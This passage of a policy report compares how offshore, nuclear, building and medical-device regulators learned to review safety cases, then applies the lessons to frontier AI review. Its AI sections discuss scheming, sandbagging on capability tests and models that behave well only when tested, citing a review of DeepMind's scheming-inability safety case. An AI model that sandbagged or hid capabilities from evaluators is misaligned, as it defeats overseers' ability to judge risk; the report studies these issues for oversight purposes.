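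At least one drilling rig owner withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing its rig in Britain. HSE had objected that the owner had not shown the risks to be tolerable or committed to upgrading the rig. This is probably the clearest example of the review keeping a doubtful installation out of British waters, but the count of refusals does not include it.

A timid reviewer might never refuse a case either. Refusal would have meant shutting down an installation, and operators did not have time to make all the necessary improvements before the deadline, so HSE accepted many cases because operators promised a programme of improvements. Baily reports that by August 1996 companies were reconsidering some of those promises and proposing other ways to reach the same goals, and HSE's inspectors had to assess the arguments for the changes. Baily does not report how many acceptances depended on promises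 or how many of those promises the operators kept, and both numbers would be needed to tell strict reviewers from timid ones.

HSE was generally willing to use its powers. Hansard (1995) shows that it issued no offshore improvement notices (formal orders to fix a problem) in 1991–92 but 34 in 1994–95. Yet by March 1995, assessing safety cases had led to only one such notice. The others presumably came from on-site inspections.

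### Key Programme 3

About a decade later, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also used inspections to find out what had become of the installations it had accepted. Its Key Programme 3 campaign, which ran from 2004 to 2007, covered nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the total. Each was legally required to have an accepted safety case. HSE had become worried about the condition of ageing equipment, and equipment failures had killed two workers in 2002. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, teams of three inspectors scored each topic red, amber or green. They also watched tests of individual safety equipment, such as emergency shutdown valves.

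Offshore Technology reports that 58% of the installations scored red or amber for the physical state of their plant. Taf Powell, then head of HSE's Offshore Division, writes in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* (2008) that the main structures and the pipes and vessels holding most of the oil and gas were in reasonably good order. But the inspectors were seriously concerned about the ventilation and doors of the refuges where crews would shelter from a fire, and about the systems that would drench the fire with water. All of these had been known problems since Piper Alpha.

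Some of the problems predated the decay. The 1995 reviewers had noticed that operators lacked meaningful performance standards for fire and gas detection, and Baily reported in 1996 that the industry was still struggling to set measurable standards for controlling fires. Key Programme 3 found operators using generic standards for critical safety equipment. These standards could not be measured, so managers onshore could not tell whether the equipment met them. HSE had identified this kind of weakness more than ten years earlier and had planned new rules and guidance to address it, but it persisted in many companies.

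The inspectors also tested the claim, made in many safety cases, that the company managed safety better than average through continuous improvement. Powell says few of these companies had any formal structure for achieving such improvement. Reviewers could hardly have discovered this from the documents, but inspectors could by asking to see how the company did it.

The reviewers of 1995 don't deserve all the blame for this. Oil prices were low in the 1990s and companies cut maintenance, so a platform could have matched its safety case when HSE accepted it and deteriorated afterwards. But a safety case is supposed to show that the operator will keep managing the risks, and reviewers seem to have examined that less closely than hardware and calculations. Only 15% of the notes in HSE's sample were about management systems. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* (Smallman, 1994) had already criticised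 the regulations for a bias towards technology. By 2007 inspectors were finding that many senior managers gave maintenance too little priority. According to a passage from HSE's report in Hansard's *North Sea Oil and Gas Industry* (2009), managers in some companies seemed to accept the decline because they expected to sell the platforms.

Mobile drilling rigs were in better overall condition than fixed platforms, even though drilling companies had been the most sceptical about safety cases. They had complained that Cullen's scheme suited big production platforms and had little to do with drilling. Powell suggests several reasons for the rigs' better condition, including their resale value, audits by the customers who hired them and regular inspections by outside bodies. HSE visited only ten such rigs, which are also simpler to maintain, so the comparison doesn't show that safety cases were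 useless. But commercial incentives and frequent inspection may have done more for the condition of the equipment than an accepted safety case did.

The industry's representatives rejected the suggestion that the installations were unsafe. A director of their trade association argued that if they had been, HSE would have had a duty to shut them down. The director was using the absence of shutdowns as evidence of safety, although HSE was meanwhile serving 18 enforcement notices over the condition of equipment.

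Major injuries to offshore workers fell from 75 in 1998–99 to 45 in 2007–08. Major oil and gas leaks, which the trade association put at about 20 a year in the past, were down to four or five. Some of that improvement may be due to the safety cases, although the regulator, HSE, suspected that companies had concentrated on everyday injuries and neglected the rarer disasters that were the cases' main concern. Leaks in the next most serious category, which included the release that destroyed Piper Alpha, still numbered 60 or 70 a year between 2005 and 2008.

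Key Programme 3 got results. A 2009 follow-up found good progress, though more work remained, according to Safety and Health Practitioner's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). But Nawaz (2025) argues in *Next Generation Verifiers* that the offshore regime is still not delivering the benefits its designers expected, and cites HSE's own studies as evidence of profound gaps.

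HSE also struggled to keep the staff it had worked hard to recruit. A serious gas leak shut down the Elgin field in March 2012, and the investigation occupied 24 of HSE's offshore inspectors. Energy Voice described HSE's staffing problem as chronic and reported that it had already contracted out 346 days of work.

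## How nuclear, building and medical device regulators learned to review safety cases

HSE's offshore reviewers learned to review safety cases by working through more than two hundred that arrived almost at once. Other regulators have learned at a different pace. Britain's nuclear inspectors have been judging safety arguments for over sixty years, usually a few at a time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began asking for safety cases in 2010, for a single type of medical device. England's Building Safety Regulator, set up after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, has only recently started reviewing them for blocks of flats.

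### Nuclear power

Inspectors had been licensing British nuclear sites for nearly twenty years before they published the standards they used. The first Safety Assessment Principles, published in 1979, covered reactors. At about that time, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then part of HSE, had 88 inspectors, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1980). The inspectorate published a version for nuclear chemical plants in 1983 and revised the reactor version in 1988, after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. In 1992 it produced a combined version, which remained in use until 2006.

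The next revision followed the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns in Japan. Britain's chief nuclear inspector found no significant gaps in the principles but recommended a review anyway, according to *ONR publishes revised Safety Assessment Principles* (2014), by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which had replaced the inspectorate. ONR also brought the principles into line with newer international standards.

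The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is revising its safety assessment principles again and expects to publish the new version in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), has a five-page chapter on safety cases and a 33-page chapter on engineering and design. This suggests that nuclear reviewers need to know far more about reactors than about safety arguments.

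Companies had built the Magnox reactors, Britain's first commercial design, before any of these principles existed. As the reactors aged, the inspectorate had their operators carry out long-term safety reviews, which compared the plants with newer standards and looked at how they had deteriorated. Nuclear site licences now require periodic safety reviews, normally every ten years. Inspectors can learn things from these reviews that they can't learn from a first safety case, because ten years of operation will show that some of the original assumptions were wrong. In a 2005 report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the UK government partly credited these reviews with the fact that no British installation needed significant corrective action to comply, though the government was assessing itself.

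In 2007 the inspectorate began assessing new reactor designs before anyone had applied to build them on a particular site. In this Generic Design Assessment, inspectors work in stages, from an overview to the detailed evidence, so that a vendor learns of serious problems while it can still change the design. They were supposed to finish assessing two designs, EDF and Areva's EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000, by mid-2011. World Nuclear News' *Last stage of UK reactor licensing* (2011) attributes the deadline mainly to national energy security, and reports that by about halfway through the assessment it was clear that some technical issues would have to be left until after the deadline.

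ONR gave the EPR and AP1000 designs interim acceptance in December 2011, after a four-year review. Nuclear Engineering International's *EPR and AP1000 pass UK design assessment* reports that more than 60 staff worked on it. ONR left 31 issues open for the EPR and 51 for the AP1000. One of the AP1000 issues required Westinghouse to submit a safety case that supported the exact design under review, and then keep the documents up to date.

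HSE had accepted many offshore safety cases on the basis of promised improvements while the platforms kept running. Interim acceptance of a reactor design was less risky because, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation noted, it did not by itself permit construction. The regulators closed the last EPR issue a year later, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Last issue with UK EPR reactor confirmed as closed* (2012). The AP1000 took far longer. Westinghouse paused its work, and the Environment Agency's *Supplement to the decision document AP1000*, which assesses the company's answers to the open issues, dates from about a decade after the process began. Most of that difference was probably due to how eager each vendor was to build, not how quickly inspectors could work.

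The inspectorate had long had trouble finding people to do all this. In 1986 and 1987 the government raised the pay of newly recruited inspectors by £4,000 a year and then agreed another £5,000, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Installations Inspectorate*. By the late 2000s the inspectorate had only 169 of the 228 trained inspectors it needed, according to Personnel Today's *25% pay increase needed to meet nuclear safety watchdog recruitment target*. Tim Stone, a government adviser, recommended offering recruits 25% more pay. In the meantime the inspectorate took on temporary staff and relied on French and American regulators for some of the work. The inspectors' union expected 50 inspectors to retire within five years, according to Prospect's *Nuclear inspectors welcome call for pay boost*.

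As a longer-term remedy for the staff shortage, a change of legal status in April 2014 gave the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) more freedom over pay. Leftly's *The reactors are coming but the nuclear inspectors are going* reports that 40% of ONR's technical staff were then over 57, down from 60% three years earlier, and that its deputy chief executive described it as "running just to stand still". A union source called the shortage entirely predictable, since Britain had not opened a nuclear power station for nearly twenty years. This fits the argument that regulators learn by doing, but it also shows that a regulator can lose what it has learned if it stops receiving cases. ONR later created a training academy, which it said doubled its in-house training capability (*HR Director features in Nuclear Institute's journal*, 2019).

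### High-rise housing

The Building Safety Regulator uses safety cases to review the safety of high-rise blocks where people already live. It separately decides whether builders may start work on new blocks or major alterations, and the well-known delays are in those decisions rather than in safety case reviews.

The person or company responsible for an occupied block writes a safety case report on its risks of fire and structural failure. When the regulator asks, they apply for a building assessment certificate, and the regulator checks the report and whether they have met other legal duties, such as involving residents in safety decisions.

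The regulator seems to refuse most of the applications it assesses. According to Cascade Risk's *What the early refusal rates tell us about safety cases*, the regulator had received 1,679 valid applications, assessed 567 and refused 73% of those, or about 410. More than 1,100 were still waiting. These numbers are only a rough guide, because Cascade Risk is a consultancy and the regulator's own regular statistics cover building control, not certificates.

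HSE refused no offshore safety cases, but refusing one would have shut down a platform. Refusing a certificate for a block of flats doesn't force the residents out, so it is much easier for a reviewer to do. An applicant can also be refused for failing one of the other duties, so a refusal doesn't always mean the safety case was bad.

It is unclear how much anyone is learning from the refusals. Brocade, a marketing blog that reproduces the regulator's answers to freedom-of-information requests, reports that the regulator did not hold the requested information on reasons for refusal. The blog also says the regulator works with refused applicants one by one and has not published general guidance on the grounds for refusal. If this is right, the regulator has refused hundreds of applications without keeping a usable tally of the reasons. HSE's offshore reviewers, by contrast, found the industry's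 common gaps because they could compare dozens of cases.

Official building control figures show how long decisions can take when a new regulator has too few reviewers. Builders need approval at a stage called gateway 2 before they start construction, and the regulator is supposed to decide on a new block within twelve weeks. From December 2025 to February 2026, the median wait for its oldest new-build applications was between 36 and 43 weeks, depending on the outcome (Building Safety Regulator, 2026).

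In 2025 the regulator set up an Innovation Unit for new-build applications. FPA's *BSR reports on applications progress* (2025) reports that good applications to the unit were being approved in 12 or 13 weeks. The regulator also began sending bundles of applications to private engineering firms. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows that these firms took a median of 12 to 14 weeks from receiving a case to a decision. In January 2026 the regulator left HSE and became a separate body.

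The Building Safety Regulator made just over 200 decisions in the first quarter of 2025 and expected to make more than 700 in the last. It reported making 368 in the twelve weeks to 28 June 2026, so it either never reached the rate it expected or didn't sustain it. By then it was approving 85% of applications to repair unsafe buildings. But applicants still had a lot to learn. NFRC's *BSR Update* (2026) reports that 298 applications between February and May were invalid or withdrawn, almost half of all submissions in the period.

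Hiring engineering firms can quickly shorten a queue of applications, but much of the experience then stays with the firms, as it did with the consultants who wrote safety cases for offshore operators. The regulator's own staff at least still handle most of the new-build applications.

### Infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers fluids such as drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate. Between 2005 and 2009, there were about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps in the United States, and 14 recalls in the most serious class. FDA had cleared many of the faulty pumps for sale. Weinstock and Miller's *Assurance Cases* describes how an FDA reviewer had about 90 days to judge more evidence than one person could read, some of which the reviewer might not understand. Paul Jones, an FDA engineer, made a similar point in *Thoughts on Assurance Cases* (2011), a set of slides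 for an industry class, which illustrated "a day in the life of a regulator" who had three more submissions due on Monday.

FDA therefore wanted safety cases partly to help reviewers find their way through the evidence. In draft guidance published in April 2010, it asked manufacturers to include a safety case, which it called an "assurance case", when they applied to sell a pump. The guidance was not legally binding, but companies began to follow it before it was final.

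Several FDA staff had already had a little practice in 2009, when they helped researchers draft a safety case for an imaginary "generic infusion pump". FDA has published much less about how it trained its reviewers than about what it wanted from manufacturers. In its supporting statement *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), FDA said it had no plans to add reviewers and did not expect reviews to take longer than the time already allotted. The British government, by comparison, had planned to nearly triple the offshore division's budget.

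In August 2010 an FDA branch chief said that manufacturers' early attempts at assurance cases for infusion pumps had not been particularly successful, according to Pharma Intelligence's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010). In *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, Wassyng, Singh and colleagues describe a fault they had seen in real industrial safety cases. The writers broke each claim into subclaims and attached evidence, but didn't explain why the subclaims together proved the claim. Wassyng and colleagues could not cite examples because the documents were confidential, which also makes it harder for others to learn from them.

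FDA and the companies disagreed about how much work this took. FDA first allowed one hour for each of the 56 hazards it had listed, then doubled the total to 112 hours after a complaint. A commenter then estimated about 560 hours for an experienced manufacturer, and said that experience had already reduced the figure, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2014). An informal survey of pump makers found an average of 12.83 person-months, or roughly 2,000 hours. FDA replied that the companies already had to do some of this work. That may explain much of the gap, but FDA also priced the hours at the wages of marketing managers and lawyers, although engineers would have to do much of the work.

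FDA tried safety cases on 30 infusion pump submissions between April 2010 and August 2012. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that they led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn applications, with no significant change in the agency's own review time. However, manufacturers took longer to answer FDA's questions, and The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says* reports that preparing the documents was delaying submissions. Clearances may have risen because companies were making better pumps, because they were explaining the same pumps better, or because a tidy argument reassured the reviewers.

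The final guidance, from December 2014, is better evidence that the agency learned something, because it includes recommendations based on FDA's experience of reviewing safety cases. FDA recommends that manufacturers argue separately that their list of hazards is complete, and that they justify their criteria for accepting a safety control. It asks those who use their own format to add a summary that helps reviewers navigate it. FDA also says its reviewers check the arguments in a safety case against data from pumps already in use.

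Skilled people were still scarce some years later. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people from several industries, including two assessors at an unnamed US federal agency. One assessor said that safety cases let the agency tell manufacturers more precisely what was wrong. But the interviewees thought that writing a convincing safety case took considerable experience, and that secrecy made it hard to find real examples to learn from.

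It is hard to say whether the safety cases made patients safer. FDA reports better results from its inspections of pump manufacturers, but it began inspecting all 20 of them in November 2011, during the pilot, and the inspections themselves may explain much of the improvement.

### How frontier AI compares

Three conditions affected how quickly reviewers could learn, and frontier AI doesn't match any one of these industries on all of them.

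| | Nuclear power | High-rise housing | Infusion pumps | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | A few new designs at a time, plus periodic reviews | Well over a thousand certificate applications | About 31 submissions a year | Probably dozens of models a year, from a handful of companies |
| Pace of change | Plants run for decades | Slow; most of the blocks already exist | Software changes, but the pump's job stays the same | New capabilities within months |
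| Feedback | Very rare accidents, which regulators study worldwide | Regular small fires and rare disasters | Thousands of reported problems a year | Frequent small failures, but none of the catastrophes that reviewers most need to judge |

The number of cases would be manageable, since a small team could properly read a few dozen a year and still see some variety. The team would learn more if it could compare them. Wassyng and colleagues warn that regulators will struggle to build experience if every company structures its safety case differently, so they propose a common template for each type of device. A template for AI would help reviewers notice what a company had left out, but it would be hard to write one that still fitted the next generation of models.

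The pace of change in AI is a much bigger problem. FDA took more than four and a half years to finalize its draft guidance, but the main hazards of a pump, such as air in the line or the wrong dose, hardly changed in that time. ONR's principles once went fourteen years without revision, and the EPR's design assessment took about five years. A frontier AI company would replace its model several times in five years. AI reviewers therefore can't build up detailed knowledge of a design that stays in use for decades, as nuclear inspectors can, and a review every ten years would be useless to them.

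For common failures, AI reviewers could get feedback much as the FDA does, by checking a developer's claims against what happens after release. For catastrophic risks, they are more like nuclear inspectors, who rarely see the accidents they are trying to prevent. Nuclear inspectors can, however, study accidents abroad and have foreign experts check their work. In one such review, ten regulatory experts from eight countries examined the British inspectorate, after an earlier mission had begun to assess whether it was ready to license new reactors (IAEA, 2009). Inspectors can also use well-tested physics to calculate how a pressure vessel will behave under conditions it has never been exposed to, which nobody can yet do for an AI model.

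Frontier AI regulators are likely to have more trouble with pay than the nuclear inspectorate did. According to Prospect's *Pay crisis threatens nuclear fallout*, a review completed in 2006 found that inspectors earned 10–12% less than the market rate. Even that gap contributed to a serious shortage of inspectors. A government hiring people who understand frontier models would compete with AI companies that can outbid it by far more.

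## Training government reviewers to judge frontier AI safety arguments

Even a regulator that paid well would mostly hire people who had never reviewed a safety case. An invented, deliberately weak example shows what they would have to learn.

### A weak argument in six steps

A developer wants to sell access to a model that writes code, and the regulator worries that customers will use it for cyberattacks. The developer makes an inability argument with two subclaims. The first is that a model adds little to the risk of a serious attack if it cannot break into a simulated company network by itself. The second is that this model cannot do so, since it failed all 20 of the developer's simulated break-ins. The developer discloses in an appendix that the model had no hacking tools and only one attempt at each break-in. The model also refused to try 12 of them, which the developer counted as failures.

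A reviewer could work through the argument like this:

1. Check the scope. The safety case has to cover the system that customers will get. Here the developer tested the model alone, but customers can connect it to hacking tools and leave it running for days.
2. Test whether the subclaims add up to the top claim. The reviewer assumes for the moment that both are true. They still don't show that the model is safe to sell, because a model that can't break into a network by itself might write the one piece of code that a skilled attacker lacks.
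3. Look for defeaters. A defeater is a fact that would undercut a claim. Some defeaters show that the claim is false, as a report of a customer using the model to break into a real network would. Others show only that the evidence doesn't support the claim. The 12 refusals do this, because a model that declines a task hasn't shown that it is unable to do it. That leaves eight failures, and a model that succeeded one time in five would fail eight times in a row about 17% of the time.
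4. Reproduce selected evidence. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers rerun some of the developer's capability tests. Under the same conditions, these tests would probably give the same misleading zero. The reviewer therefore asks for a version of the model that doesn't refuse, connects it to tools and allows ten attempts at each break-in. If the model can manage a particular break-in one time in ten, a single attempt will miss this 90% of the time, but ten attempts will miss it only 35% of the time. Suppose the model now completes five of the 20. The second subclaim is false.
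5. Judge the remaining doubt. If the model had still failed every time, the reviewer's own tests might have been too weak, or the model might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewer has to decide whether that doubt is small enough, given the harm the model could do.
6. Record a decision. The reviewer rejects the safety case, lists the defeaters and explains what evidence could change the verdict. A good record also contains predictions that somebody can check later.

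Real developers also have to decide how to count refusals. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, reports that OpenAI counted them as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, assuming the model could have done what it declined to do. That may overstate what a model can do, which is the safer mistake in an inability argument. But a new reviewer could easily miss this choice because, as Martino Lena objects, nothing in OpenAI's system card distinguishes it from a purely technical one.

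### A review of a real safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro internally. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It said a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that tests showed this model lacked them.

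*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes what six outside reviewers found after spending about a day a week on the safety case for three months. Many of the problems concerned scope. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the safety case had informed any decision to deploy the model. The safety case also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers supplied a definition: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

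The reviewers also looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both cases show that one change can get past ordinary oversight and do enormous damage. This weakens the claim that a hostile model would need exceptional stealth, even though Google DeepMind could reply that these were accidents and its argument was about scheming.

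The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the same abilities in actual use, partly because nothing ruled out sandbagging. This was a harsh standard for a document that may only have been research. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise the document as unusually explicit and regard its gaps as typical of the field.

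Some of the six team members had never worked on safety cases. Before the structured analysis, each member read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, and the combined list already contained many of the main problems. Members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance spotted more. The structured analysis left out some of these early doubts, including that the safety case addressed whether the model *could* scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Evidently, a method can narrow reviewers' attention as well as direct it.

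### How many flaws reviewers find

There is little research on how well people review safety arguments. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two of their team separately read three real safety cases and mark any faulty reasoning. The cases covered flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, a Swiss nuclear waste store, and the whole European air traffic system. The two readers then compared their findings and agreed on which passages were really flawed.

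| Safety case | Flaws found by reviewer A | Flaws found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft spacing | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Nuclear waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Only 8 of the 45 flaws were found by both reviewers. Even this overlap overstates how much they agreed, because the four shared flaws in the aircraft-spacing case were all instances of one bad inference that the argument repeated. The reviewers found 14 other flaws in that safety case, but none in common.

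Greenwell and colleagues did not set out to measure agreement, and two researchers are a tiny sample. They also picked safety cases that readers without specialist knowledge could follow, and for two of these they read only the argument diagrams, which ran to nine pages and two pages. A frontier AI safety case would be longer and more technical, so there is no obvious reason to expect a single official to do better with one.

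A computer program cannot easily check the logic instead. Graydon points out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that none of the kinds of flaw in those three safety cases was purely a matter of logical form. For example, a program told that banks are next to rivers, and that the Desert Bank is a bank, will conclude that the Desert Bank is next to a river, a mistake that a person sees at once.

Whether training helps is largely untested. Reviewer A knew more about logic and found a wider variety of flaws, which is slight evidence that training helps. Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers, and planned controlled trials with students and engineers to test whether the list made them more accurate. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, wanted to test regulators. They suspected that regulators could check compliance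 with detailed standards but couldn't judge a safety argument that didn't rely on such standards. But they doubted that enough regulators would take part, and recognized that it would be hard to write a realistic test argument with an undisputed right answer.

Practitioners have had to manage without such evidence. In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) reviewed the available evaluation methods. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases. The interviewees most often mentioned review by colleagues, searching for defeaters and comparing the argument with a checklist, but the popularity of these methods doesn't show that they work. A checklist would at least have reminded the reviewer in the invented example to ask how the developer had counted refusals, provided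 the checklist's author had already thought of that problem.

### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer who has found no fatal flaw still has to tell a decision-maker how sure to be. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate this for a small part of an inability argument about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply, so being 95% sure of the whole requires being about 99.3% sure of each:

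0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Someone who was 95% sure of each component could be only about 70% sure of the whole. Some components are judgements about the future, such as what attackers will do with a model, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of those. A developer could ease the problem by giving several different arguments for the same claim, so that if one failed, the others could still support it.

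The practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed distrusted numerical methods, with some reason. An earlier attempt to reproduce published examples of these methods had mostly failed or produced implausible results. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case graded the evidence in words, from strong support to evidence against. The two members who did the grading found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the grades weren't directly useful. A decision-maker would probably learn more from being told which subclaim the reviewer trusts least, and why, than from a single percentage.

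### AI as the reviewer's assistant

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The researchers had four language models review safety cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found real problems but sometimes invented others or made comments too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. These models are now well behind the frontier, and current ones would very likely do better.

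AI can also suggest defeaters. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, found that language models could identify both known and unforeseen defeaters for two systems. Someone then has to sort the good suggestions from the bad. People graded one set of 171 AI-generated defeaters by hand, marking the parts of each as missing, generic or specific. The defeaters concerned a car's cruise control and the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an attempt to automate this grading.

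An official who starts with an AI model's list of defeaters may become good at sorting suggestions without learning to find the problems. It would be better for officials to read the safety case and write down their doubts before consulting the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly recommend that members of human teams assess a case individually before discussing it, so that the first opinion doesn't shape all the others. A regulator should also be wary of using a developer's model to review that developer's safety case, especially if the question is whether the model can deceive people.

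### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain already has a public body with many of the necessary skills. The AI Security Institute reports that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and some of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its parent ministry, DSIT, allots it £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30 in its research plans. The institute may receive more, because those plans predate the AI package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which was partly meant to protect the country from threats.

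The AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases since 2024, when it explained in *Safety cases at AISI* that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of the time. It therefore planned to write sketches of safety cases and look for weaknesses in other people's. Its first partners included two frontier AI companies, the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Researchers disagreed widely about which safety methods would work, and the institute treated this as a reason to start early, since publishing a sketch would let others criticise it. But it warned that experience with safety cases for less capable models would be "helpful but insufficient". That fits the view that a reviewer's habits carry over to harder arguments better than technical judgement does.

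However, the institute is a research organisation within a ministry, not a regulator, and it depends on companies to let it test models before release. Companies don't always agree, and Martino Lena reports that Anthropic gave it no such access to its model Mythos 5.1. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, October 2026) described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. New legal powers would secure its access to models, but company staff might talk less freely to people who could later use what they said against them.

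### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has the powers that the British institute lacks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Companies can show that they comply with the law by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models and requires signatories to give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each one. Each report describes the model, the company's risk assessment and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

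The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. In practice, the company must file with the Office, and the Office can act afterwards, which suits reviewers who are still learning.

Reviewers will learn more from the reports if they can compare them. Martino Lena complains that companies still decide for themselves what counts as an adequate justification, and proposes that the next revision of the code include a public list of the points where every company has to make a judgement call. Each company would then explain its decisions. Even with few reports, officials could see, for instance, that one company counts refusals as failures while its rivals count them as successes.

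After only four months of enforcement, it is too early to tell how much the AI Office has learned from the first reports. Its legal powers won't help much if too few of its staff can follow the safety arguments.

### Staff, access and practice

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, which gives a rough idea of how many reviewers a regulator would need. At that rate, a regulator that received 30 safety cases a year would need ten full-time reviewers. But that review covered only one kind of risk and one round of comments. Covering four risks in two rounds for each model would take 80 reviewers, not far below the reported number of technical staff at the British institute, who also have research to do. Experienced reviewers would presumably work faster. Six people working full time could also put in the same hours in under three weeks instead of three months.

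Secondments, in which companies lend staff to the regulator, would bring in people who know how developers test their models. The pay gap would matter less if the company kept paying their salaries, but the reviewers would then have an obvious reason not to offend their employer. At the least, staff on loan should not review models made by their own employer or its direct competitors. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend outside experts whose explicit job is to find flaws in a safety case. A regulator could also hire these experts quickly, but it might lose much of the experience when they leave.

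Expert reviewers can do little without access to the developer. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had almost no contact with the company, so it spent much of its time reconstructing information that the company could have supplied, such as how the model might cause harm. With closer contact, the team could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. A regulator with the AI Office's powers could require the company to provide it. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

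Mock reviews would help regulators that see few safety cases. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that new teams practise on a small safety case that another team has already reviewed, and then compare results. A regulator could also plant flaws in a practice safety case, such as the refusals in the invented example, and count how many each trainee finds. Trainees would then get prompt and accurate feedback, which they can't get from real catastrophic risks, and the regulator could test whether checklists or AI assistance improve their scores. This would also avoid the problem that worried Holloway and Johnson, because the regulator would know at least some of the right answers. But trainees would practise finding only the kinds of mistakes that somebody already knows how to make.

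Two countries could also review the same safety case separately and then exchange their lists of defeaters. Judging by the results of Greenwell and colleagues, the second team would probably find many that the first had missed. Graydon suggests comparing assessors because wide disagreement reveals, before any accident, that at least some of them are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both teams may have missed the same flaw. The developer would also have to show both governments its confidential material, and might refuse unless the law in both countries required it.

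None of these measures deals with models that can detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only during tests, a skilled reviewer will see the same reassuring results as a novice. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a decision when the possible harm is this severe, and they also want evidence about how the developer builds and oversees the model. Training can teach reviewers to recognise when a safety case rests entirely on such tests. Reviewers should not accept such a case as showing that the model is safe, even if the developer has no better evidence.

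## Safety case teams and reports inside AI developers

Government reviewers, however well trained, can only judge what developers send them. A few AI companies already publish documents that come close to safety cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's in detail, and its reviews are some of the best evidence on whether a company gets better at writing these documents with practice.

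### Authors, reviewers and auditors

Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers divide the work using the Three Lines Model, which companies commonly use to allocate responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who build and run the product. The second is risk specialists, who advise the builders and challenge their judgements. The third is internal auditors, who tell the board whether everyone else is doing their job. In an AI company, the staff who train a model and build its safeguards might write the safety case, a separate risk team would review it, and senior management would decide on the release. An auditor would check afterwards whether the reviewers had seen all the relevant evidence and whether management had kept to the conditions of the approval.

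Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff report on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a capability threshold. In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it would extend these reviews to large internal deployments.

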